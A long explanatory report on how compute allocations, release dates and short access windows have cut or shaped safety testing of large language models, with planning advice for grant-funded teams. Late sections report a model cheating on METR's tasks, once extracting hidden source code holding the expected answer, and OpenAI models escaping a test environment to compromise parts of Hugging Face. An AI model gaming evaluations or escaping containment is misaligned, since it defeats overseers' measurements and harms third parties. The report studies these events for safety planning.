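Here m is a recent average of the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error, and v is a recent average of the gradient's square. ε (epsilon) prevents division by zero. It makes almost no difference when √v is much larger than ε. But if √v is 10⁻⁷, an ε of 10⁻⁸ shrinks the change by 9%, and an ε of 10⁻⁵ shrinks it by 99%. Gradients for individual parameters tend to get smaller as models grow, so an ε that does little harm in a small model can nearly stop parts of a large one from learning.

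*LLM-jp-3 and beyond* (Oda, 2025) traces the problem to a value that should have been 10⁻⁸ but was set to 10⁻⁵, the figure in Meta's report on the LLaMA 2 models. NII published two of the faulty versions, trained on 0.7 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens (*Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2*). Even if the second was a continuation of the first, the faulty training covered more text than the whole original plan. NEDO does not say how much of the faulty training used GENIAC's compute hours.

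### Would a short ablation have caught it?

After finding the fault, LLM-jp, the research group that NII organises, trained with both values and found that the model learned about three times faster with 10⁻⁸. Comparing the two values therefore does reveal the problem, but a team has to think of doing it.

It is less clear that a short comparison on a small model would have been enough. Oda's timeline shows that the group also restarted its models with 1.8 billion and 13 billion parameters, which suggests that the setting mattered at those sizes too. Training a model with 1.8 billion parameters takes about a hundredth of the compute needed for one with 172 billion on the same text. But Oda blames the setting for failures in large models specifically, and Suzuki warns that lessons from small models often don't help above 100 billion parameters. The group later had this problem with an ablation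 it used to find the fastest method of dividing a new model with 32 billion parameters among its GPUs. In the real training run, the method it found tended to run out of memory or cause hardware errors.

Someone would also have had to suspect ε out of a long list of settings. In 2024, while the 172-billion-parameter run was under way, NVIDIA published a table of its main settings, which had seven entries and did not include ε. BigScience used an ε of 10⁻⁸ in its experiments for BLOOM because it copied its settings from GPT-3. Neither team seems to have compared values of ε before its main run, so BigScience may have been luckier in which model it copied.

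There is no direct evidence that NII ran no comparison because of limited compute. The team had a published value from a well-known model, and if it trusted that value, it had little reason to test it on any budget. NII had also run an earlier trial with a 175-billion-parameter model on ABCI, so it had some experience with training at this scale.

Scarce compute may still partly explain why the team trusted a published setting. Suzuki points out that few organisations can build models above 100 billion parameters, and that they do so only a few times, so there is little knowledge that other teams can use directly. That gives a team a reason to copy a published setting. Running a comparison in the spring of 2024 would also have used part of a four-month allocation. Compute is therefore a plausible indirect cause, but this is different from planning an ablation and cancelling it as the deadline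 approaches.

NII eventually found the fault through evaluations, which it ran every few thousand steps during training. In written answers to questions about its research, NII (2024) explains that poor results led to an investigation, which found the wrong setting. It adds that testing saved checkpoints doesn't take much compute. These evaluations tested the model's abilities, but they show how a small amount of testing can save a great deal of training.

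The fault delayed the whole family of models. Oda's timeline also includes a run with 70 billion parameters that the group did not repeat, and the finished family has no model of that size. Oda does not explain why, but if the lost compute was the cause, the group gave up a model and kept its safety test.

For that test, NII put 181 questions from a Japanese safety dataset to the finished model, and seven answers failed, a rate of 3.9% with a 95% margin of about 2.8 percentage points. With so few questions, the test would have taken very little compute, and NII ran it on a model completed four months after the GENIAC allocation ended. NII also saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 292,812-step training run and plans to release them, so other researchers could later find out when in training the unsafe answers appeared.

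### PLaMo-100B and the run nobody repeated

Preferred Elements finished within its GENIAC support period. According to slides from a Google Cloud conference, pretraining took about three months and the project ran between February and May 2024. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) reports training on 2 trillion tokens, followed by training on instructions and preferences.

Abe and colleagues also give the plainest account of an ablation that a team left out because it needed too much compute. Large training runs can become unstable, so the team added two protections. One rescales numbers inside the part of the model that relates words to each other, and the other penalises the model when its raw outputs grow too large. The run was stable, but the team cannot tell whether it would have been stable without them. Finding out would take another pretraining run of the same size, which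 they call "too costly". In small experiments, they had found only that neither protection made the model worse.

A safety ablation at this scale, such as a test of a data filter, would need as much compute as the missing run, which was not itself a safety check. For PLaMo-100B, it would have meant another three months of pretraining on the same machines.

Smaller experiments did help the team fix a different fault. To save time, the team had computed the model's final layer with 8-bit numbers. The usual measure of training progress looked fine, but the model did poorly on benchmarks. The team reproduced the problem in smaller experiments, found that the penalty on raw outputs was unusually high with 8-bit numbers, and switched the layer to 16 bits. A team that left its evaluations until the end of the allocation would have found this fault too late to correct.

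The team found another mistake only after the last stage of training. Its training data accidentally included eight English prompts from MT-Bench, a conversation test it used to evaluate the model, and it did not remove them. The data did not include the reference answers or the Japanese version of the prompts, so the effect on the scores was probably small. Abe and colleagues say they left the prompts in because they discovered them so late, but do not say whether they still had compute hours to repeat the training.

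Abe and colleagues report three sets of benchmarks, for language understanding, conversation and knowledge of Japan, but no safety evaluation or red-teaming. They mention one safety measure, which was to train the model only on the answers during the instruction stage, and not on the users' questions, partly so that it wouldn't pick up aggressive language. They don't report testing whether this worked. They also say they are considering the safety and ethics of language models, and refer readers to a company statement.

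The funder's choice of tests may have influenced what the teams tested. GENIAC compared the models it supported on a common leaderboard, and both Preferred Elements and NII reported scores on it. The scores Abe and colleagues took from it measure language ability and conversation. NII also ran its safety questions, and LLM-jp has a working group on safety.

### Pilot runs and partial ablations

NICT used one allocation for experiments and another for its main run. Its *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発* describes a project on ABCI from 29 January to 30 March 2025. NICT used the project to train pilot models with 8 billion and 16 billion parameters, check its software, estimate training speed and look for a good data mixture. It had learned from earlier models that data and settings often affect performance in unexpected ways.

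The main allocation ran from 15 April 2025 to 30 March 2026, according to NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. It began two weeks after the pilots ended. This schedule protected the pilots, because their hours expired before the large run could use them, but it didn't protect tests of the finished model. Pilots of this size might also have missed a fault like NII's, if it only shows clearly in much larger models.

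LLM-jp took a different approach for its next family, LLM-jp-4. It wanted to know which of five changes to the training data improved the model. Testing every combination would take 2⁵, or 32, training runs, each costing millions of yen. Oda reports that the group ran eight instead, using a method called fractional factorial design. Each change was present in half of the runs and absent from the other half, in a pattern that differed from change to change. The estimated effect of a change is:

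effect = average score with the change − average score without it

Each of the five estimates uses all eight runs, so the group learned much more than it would have from eight separate before-and-after comparisons. Only one change, adding a collection of mathematical text, clearly helped.

Testing five changes in only eight runs saves 24 runs, but the design can't fully separate the effect of one change from the joint effect of certain pairs of others. If two datasets help only when a model trains on both, a third dataset that did nothing may appear to help. A team that used this method to find out which of several safety measures worked would face the same risk.

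The group has also moved towards longer ablations. It compared ways of lowering the learning rate in runs of about 500,000 steps, to see how each behaved in realistic training. That is more steps than the whole LLM-jp-3 172B run, although each step takes less compute with a smaller model.

### How much the gaps prove

A report that mentions no safety checks is weak evidence that the team ran none. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) set out to measure carbon emissions and water use. They count the 574,564 GPU-hours of pretraining because electricity and hardware depend on them, and they had no reason to list red-teaming. NICT's document, a short public summary of a year's work, mentions the aim of building safe models with an industrial partner but describes no tests of any kind.

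A team may also test its model on a departmental machine after its grant report is due, or publish the model and leave the tests to outside researchers. For example, anyone who looked only at BigScience's own experiments would miss the toxicity results from Stanford.

Cuts can also go unreported, because teams have little reason to list tests they considered and rejected. The note by Le Scao, Fan and colleagues about the missing SuperGLUE tasks is unusual. A report from a team that never planned any red-teaming will look the same as one from a team that planned it and ran out of time.

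The sample also leans towards projects that went well. Teams whose training overran so badly that they had no usable model when the allocation ended rarely write technical reports, yet they are the most likely to have dropped checks. LLM-jp is an exception because its policy is to publish failures as well as successes. After it shared its findings about ε, it learned that at least one other organisation, which Oda does not name, had run into the same problem.

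BLOOM skews the sample in the same direction. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report intervening less often than teams on comparable projects, so their run provides little evidence about what happens to checks when training goes badly. Teams on open projects may also care more about testing than teams on closed ones, which would make the sample look better than the field as a whole.

Five cases are too few to show that teams rarely drop safety checks for lack of hours. Even if the five were a random sample and every team had reported its cuts honestly, finding no such case would be consistent with a true rate of up to 45%.

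Funders have better evidence than the public of what teams left out, because they see both the proposal and the results. NEDO reports that NII planned to train on 1.35 trillion tokens and had completed 0.4 trillion by the end date. It gives no such figures for evaluations.

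## Have AI companies cut safety testing for lack of time or compute?

Teams on public grants rarely list the tests they gave up, but more is known about AI companies because employees have talked to journalists and outside testers publish dated accounts of their work. These sources describe several cuts since 2023, most of which resulted from a release date, a manager's refusal to provide compute, or limits on outsiders' access to a model. There seems to be no public account of a company dropping a safety check because an allocation ended. The closest case is a research team at OpenAI whose managers reset its compute budget every quarter.

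### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Some of the planned work was close to red-teaming, such as automating the search for harmful behaviour and training misaligned models on purpose to see whether the team's methods would catch them.

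The promise was vague. OpenAI gave no figure for the compute it had secured. It pledged the compute to the problem of alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work outside Superalignment. It also set no timetable. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

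These readings lead to very different budgets. If OpenAI had secured 100 million GPU-hours by July 2023, the team would have received 20 million hours in its first year on the first reading, 5 million on the second and 1 to 2 million on the third. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months, so on the third reading it could have supplied very little compute without having broken its promise by then.

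About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got its compute from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra GPU time, known as "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

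Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the team's only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he stopped working with the team after the failed removal. The team published one study, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

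In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the shortfall in the New Yorker. In excerpts quoted in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, four people who worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

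The 1% to 2% isn't directly comparable with the pledge, which was a share of the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had since tripled, 2% of it would equal 6% of the earlier amount, slightly more than the 5% a year that an even schedule would require. But Murati reportedly dismissed the commitment instead of telling Leike that the team was on schedule, which counts against this generous reading.

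The quarterly budget makes this the closest known case to an expiring allocation, but the end of the quarter doesn't seem to have caused the shortage. Managers gave the team little compute and refused to add more, so a later end date would not have given it more. The end date would have mattered if the team had asked late in a quarter for a few more days to finish an experiment and been refused, but Kahn does not report when the requests came. The team was also studying future systems rather than approving models for release, so its experience is weak evidence about tests that have to finish before a launch.

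### From months to days

The best-known report of shortened testing came from the Financial Times in April 2025. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, it reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, and fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless.

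The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources attributed the cuts to competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. That makes the release date the main cause.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models on dangerous material, to find out how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave such a result for the earlier GPT-4o but none for newer models. These tests need GPU time, purpose-made data and outside experts, and the published summaries don't show which of these was missing.

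Another complaint, from a former technical employee, was that it is bad practice to test an earlier checkpoint of a model and then release a later one. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required it to run the specially trained versions.

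Heidecke's point about automation is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, such as the agent evaluations by Kapoor and colleagues. It is less convincing for human red-teaming and for inventing new tests, which take people as long as before.

The comparison of days with months also overstates the change for some testers. METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card, the public document that describes the models and their safety tests. METR still described the time as relatively short, in a passage quoted in a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had tested the models only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and expected higher scores with more effort.

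OpenAI added a section on the models' written reasoning to the same system card on 24 April 2025, eight days after the release. OpenAI may have run the test late, or it may only have finished writing it up late.

An earlier model, GPT-4o, provides clearer evidence that a launch date can come before the tests are complete. OpenAI planned the launch party before it had run the safety tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Outside red-teamers worked from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on 13 May. Some of the later work may have concerned features not yet public.

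### How long outside testers get

Several companies let outside groups test their models before release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the published testing times and then spot-checked the results. The table lists most of the testing times for 2024 to 2026. Besides METR and AISI, the testers include Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which looks for biological dangers.

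| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
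| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times show no single trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks in under a year, over the same months in which the Financial Times reported cuts. AISI's time with Anthropic's largest models fell from eight days to three working days between November and February. Many companies don't publish testing times, so these ten may not be typical. None of the ten reached the 20 working days that an EU code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

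*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that independent groups have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch, and that access is still at the developer's discretion.

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, which will find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. A null result from such testing is weak evidence, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

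Short testing windows suit developers because they fit release schedules and take up less staff time. They also help testers in one way, because a model can change a great deal in 20 working days, and a group that starts early may test something quite different from the version customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who can't offer more time could partly make up for it by giving testers deeper access. For instance, testers who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer need fewer repeated attempts to measure how often it would give a harmful one.

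### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI, includes a dated log of the work. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was the final version. On 12 November it heard that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that notice, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November.

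The log shows that a two-week test has little slack. More than half the time had passed when the notice came, and a similar notice three days later would have come after the draft went out. METR does not complain about the schedule, though, and it was generous with compute, allowing the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation until then.

METR left some work out. It wanted to compare the model's performance with OpenAI's own agent software and with METR's, but "infrastructure reasons" prevented it from running both on exactly the same tasks. It also decided not to assess whether the model might sabotage its developer, although it had done so for GPT-5. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with OpenAI. More GPU-hours would not obviously have solved either problem.

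Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a safety check skipped for lack of time. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, according to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes. More compute would not have helped Apollo much, because people had to design the experiments first.

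METR published another outside review of the same model in March, weeks after the model's release. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, using a version that Anthropic shared on 11 February.

### Access that runs out

By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to test a model, down from weeks. They also shared capped connections, so having less time meant they had less compute too.

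A made-up example shows how the two limits multiply. If ten groups equally share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute, each gets 144 million tokens a day. In three days, a group gets 432 million tokens, enough for eight attempts at a task if each attempt can use up to 50 million. In three weeks, it could make 60 attempts. A group with only three days might therefore lower the limit per attempt to fit in more tasks, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

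Testers have little power to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive tests to this. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

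An outside tester is therefore in a similar position to a team on a public grant. Somebody else provides the compute, and access ends on a date the tester can't move. If a pre-release window counts as an allocation, Apollo's missing assessment is an example of work lost to an end date. Unlike with a grant, the company chooses the date to suit its launch, and the machines keep running afterwards. Testers can usually keep studying the public version, but without any special access they had before.

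Some gaps in testing come from the testers' side. METR warns that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. Tests are also becoming harder to build. For one test, EquiStamp would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, and its head said the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead.

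### Which cause explains which cut

Most of the cases so far fall under release dates or outside access. OpenAI reportedly ran some misuse tests only on older models, but the table leaves this case out because the cause is unknown.

| Case | Work lost or shortened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Ambitious research projects | Refusal of compute |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Red-teaming still under way at launch | Release date |
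| o3, 2025 | Time for testing | Release date |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Exact comparison of agent software | METR's infrastructure |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Assessment of sabotage | Unclear scope and limited outside access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Apollo's formal assessment | Outside access too short before release |
| Various models, 2026 | Large outside evaluations | Limits on outside access |
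| Various public models | METR's measurements | METR's limited capacity |

None of the eight cases was caused by the end of a compute allocation. The release date and outside access are hard to separate as causes, because companies often give outside testers access only once they have a nearly finished model and a launch date. Both problems could be addressed by launching later or giving testers access earlier, but not by letting the developer keep its GPUs for longer.

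The lack of known cases doesn't prove that safety teams never lose compute when an allocation expires. Companies keep their internal budgets secret, even from the outside testers who wrote much of the public evidence. An employee whose test was cut at the end of a quarter might also tell a journalist that the company had refused it. But a large company can usually find a few hundred GPU-hours for an evaluation if its managers want the result. A fixed end date is more likely to matter for a start-up that rents its cluster, and no start-up seems to have published an account of this.

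### Evidence of more testing

Testing has also expanded in some ways. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous work, deception, offensive hacking and help with laboratory biology. In *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called its own part a big step forward. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

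Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a wide range of tests, including harder tests of its safeguards and checks for sabotage, cheating and awareness of being tested. AISI had this model for three working days, and Apollo declined to assess it. A company can therefore expand its internal testing while outsiders get less time. Internal testing can't replace outside testing, because outsiders have less reason to want a good result.

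More access doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

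The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, if METR discarded attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust, but based partly on other scores from OpenAI, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Running the same tests for another month would have produced more disputed attempts of the same kind.

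METR does not mention a shortage of time in that report. This is only moderate evidence that METR had enough time, because the agreement let OpenAI review the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Some researchers want to test models earlier instead of lengthening the final testing window. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm then. METR also wrote after testing o3 that capability tests before release are not enough alone. Earlier tests would provide some results even if the schedule later overran. As the complaint about OpenAI's checkpoints shows, they would not fully replace a test of the finished model, because later training can change how a model behaves.

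### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A recent incident illustrates Hobbhahn's warning. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. In August the company announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring, an automatic system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

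OpenAI also paused a major training run and kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to better-protected systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, put training first. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

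The pause shows that a company can put safety ahead of its schedule after a serious incident, but not that routine tests now get more time. A pause can also delay safety tests, because the new rules apply to evaluations as well as training.

A team with a fixed end date would find OpenAI's measures much harder to copy. BigScience had its machines for 18 weeks, so a two-week pause would have used up 11% of its allocation, more than its planned margin. The monitoring also increases compute use during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. In the earlier example of a million-hour allocation, a team that added such monitoring without planning for it would have no hours left to test the finished model.

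## How can a team plan its hours so that the checks survive?

A team whose allocation ends on a fixed date has to plan early, while it can still reassign hours. Nobody seems to have compared teams that plan in different ways, so the support for each step comes from arithmetic, developers' accounts of their own runs, and experiments on mostly small models.

### Which checks can wait

The first step is to sort the planned checks by whether they need the cluster. Checks that can run elsewhere don't have to finish before the allocation expires, and moving them frees cluster hours for the rest.

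| Check | Can it wait until after the end date? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or red-teaming of the final model | Yes | A saved copy, and another machine that can run it |
| Tests of how a behaviour developed during training | Yes | Checkpoints saved along the way |
| Small ablations | Yes | Saved data, code and settings |
| Ablations that need hundreds of GPUs | No | This cluster, or another grant |
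| Monitoring of the training run | No | Software that works on the first day |
| Any test whose result could change the training | No | Hours left to retrain |

Whether another machine can run the model depends mostly on memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB and fits on one GPU. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, takes up 352 GB, so it needs at least five 80 GB GPUs, including some spare memory for running the model. A department with one eight-GPU machine could test either model. A department with only one GPU would have to test a BLOOM-sized model before the allocation expires.

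The plan should name a person, a machine and a week for each postponed test, and nobody should release the model before then.

The team can also use this sorting to order its work in the last days. A short evaluation goes first because it takes few hours and may reveal a fault while the team still has GPUs to investigate it. Large ablations come next because they can't run elsewhere, while the longer tests of the saved model can finish on another machine. A team with no other machine should run the longer tests before the ablations, since it could otherwise run out of hours with a good explanation of the model but few tests of it.

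### What to copy off the cluster

A team can postpone a test only if the files it needs survive, and training jobs often write to the least protected storage. According to OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*, Oak Ridge keeps data for 90 days after a project ends, except for data in its work directories. Those have no backups, and files there become eligible for deletion after 90 days even while the project is running, so a checkpoint from April could be gone by August.

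Other centres restrict data in different ways. Under NERSC's *Data Management Policy*, temporary "scratch" files become eligible for deletion one week after a user's account closes. NCSA, a computing centre at the University of Illinois, keeps user data for 90 days after an allocation ends, but according to its *Data Retention Policy*, users may have lost access by then and need staff to retrieve it. NLR's *data retention policy* limits each home directory to 50 GB, which is too little for a model with 32 billion parameters, since that takes up 64 GB.

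The model's parameters are enough for testing. To continue training, the team also needs the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. The full set of files typically takes up at least six times as much space as the parameters alone. The team should also copy the settings, the exact version of the code and a record of the training data. Without that record, nobody can check later whether test questions leaked into the training text.

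The model's answers to test questions are also worth saving, because another machine can grade them. In the GISTBench evaluation, grading took two thirds of the GPU time.

A team should copy its files throughout the run, because moving 20 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost two days. Hugging Face saves a checkpoint every two hours, uploads it to outside storage immediately and deletes the local copy only after confirming the upload. It learned to be careful after a leftover command deleted the whole checkpoint folder on the last day of training an earlier model, StarCoder. Hugging Face had a copy from the previous day, so it had to repeat only one day of training, but it could not have done so if the allocation had ended that night.

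### Rehearsing the tests

The evaluation software should work before the main run starts, because a team that first tries it in the last week will spend that week fixing it. Hugging Face describes making this mistake with SmolLM3. Under a tight deadline, it began training before many of its tests for the finished assistant were ready, and one for long documents came only a few days before the release.

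A rehearsal needs only a small public model and a few GPU-hours. The team saves the model in the format the main run will produce, then runs every test from start to finish, including the grading. Hugging Face also recommends checking that the software reproduces other models' published scores and reading some of the answers by hand. For safety tests, it makes sense to include a model known to behave badly, because a broken grader might mark every answer as safe.

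The rehearsal also lets the team measure the compute needed for testing instead of guessing. If answers stay the same length, GPU time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a test that takes two GPU-hours on a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 60 on a 30-billion-parameter model. Models that reason at length before answering need more.

### Testing during the run

If a team tests intermediate checkpoints, it will have some results even if it loses the last weeks of its allocation. The tests can also catch faults in time to save the run. The SmolLM3 team automatically ran a set of evaluations on every checkpoint. After about a trillion tokens, the evaluations showed the model doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the usual measure of training progress looked normal. The cause was that the team had split the model's layers across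 pairs of GPUs and given both halves the same random starting numbers. The team found and fixed the fault within a day, then restarted the run.

Those evaluations measured ability. Early safety results are harder to interpret because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions can't meaningfully refuse a request, and later training may change its behaviour. One remedy is to give a mid-run checkpoint a short version of the later training and run the safety tests on that model. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for ability when they compared data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to further training.

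Setting aside time for people to talk to the checkpoints is also worthwhile. At Hugging Face, these conversations revealed a bug that the benchmark scores had not shown. It had deleted every system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model) from the training data.

### A stopping rule

In the overrun formula, the checks lose hours because the team always finishes training. Under a stopping rule, the team instead stops training when the hours left equal the hours the checks need, or when the days left equal the days the checks need, whichever comes first.

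In the million-hour example, the checks need 100,000 hours, so training stops at 900,000. On 400 GPUs the checks take about ten and a half days, so training must also stop at least 11 days before the end date. If training overruns by 10%, the full run would need 935,000 hours, so stopping at 900,000 gives up 3.7% of the planned training tokens but leaves enough hours for every check.

| Overrun | Hours training needs | Tokens given up with the rule | Checks lost without it |
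|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 892,500 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 935,000 | 3.7% | 35% |
| 15% | 977,500 | 7.9% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 1,020,000 | 11.8% | 100% |

The table assumes that training is slower than planned throughout. If the team instead loses 85,000 hours to a failed start and then trains at the planned speed, it gives up 4.1% of the tokens. If the centre takes back 50,000 hours, training has to stop earlier, at 850,000 hours, and the team then gives up 9.1% of the tokens if training overruns by 10%.

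The team should write the rule down before training begins and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the training run. At 900,000 hours the model will probably still be improving, and one more day of training will look harmless. The team should also rank extra checks to run if training finishes early, because otherwise the spare hours may go into more training.

### Schedules that let the end move

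How much an early stop harms the model depends on the learning rate, which teams normally start high and lower towards the end. For years the usual method was a cosine schedule:

learning rate at step t = low + ½ × (peak − low) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The team has to choose T, the total number of steps, in advance. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that a checkpoint from halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished run of half the length, because T affects the learning rate at every step. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that models that resume training after the cosine has ended do worse than models with a schedule of the right length.

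Stopping a training run slightly early does little harm. On a cosine schedule whose lowest learning rate is 10% of the peak, a run that stops 3.7% early ends at 10.3% of the peak. Ettinger and colleagues set the schedule of their 32-billion-parameter model for 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped at 5.5 trillion, with the rate only 3.5% above its target. BLOOM's training also ended before its learning rate had stopped falling. But a run that stops halfway ends at 55% of the peak rate, and the model is clearly unfinished. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tuned separate cosine schedules for runs of different lengths and found that checkpoints from a long run fell far short of the best result possible at shorter lengths.

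With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a team doesn't have to choose T at the start. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls over roughly the last 10% to 20%. *Survey of Optimizers* compares training to moving along a valley. At a high rate the model makes progress along the valley but bounces between its sides, and lowering the rate at the end lets it settle at the bottom.

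With this schedule, the team sets the end of the run when it starts the decay. To finish at 900,000 hours, it must start the decay at 810,000 if the decay takes 10% of the run, or at 720,000 if it takes 20%. By then the team knows how fast the cluster runs. The decay's length is fixed once it begins, so the team should start it slightly early in case the machines slow down.

The evidence on how long the decay should last is mixed. Hugging Face compared a cosine schedule with decays of 10% and 20% on a 1-billion-parameter model, found similar final results, and chose 10% for SmolLM3. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of small language models, only the 20% decay matched the cosine, with a loss (the model's prediction error) of 3.125. The 10% decay reached 3.234, worse than the 3.188 reached with no decay. That is odd, because Hugging Face saw its models improve steadily throughout the decay. A team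 that can't test this might reserve 20% for the decay, since that worked in both cases.

The length of the run still matters under this schedule, since the best peak learning rate may depend on how much text the team expects to use. Continuing training after a decay also wastes the compute used for the decay. The team should therefore copy the checkpoint from just before the decay off the cluster, in case it wins another grant.

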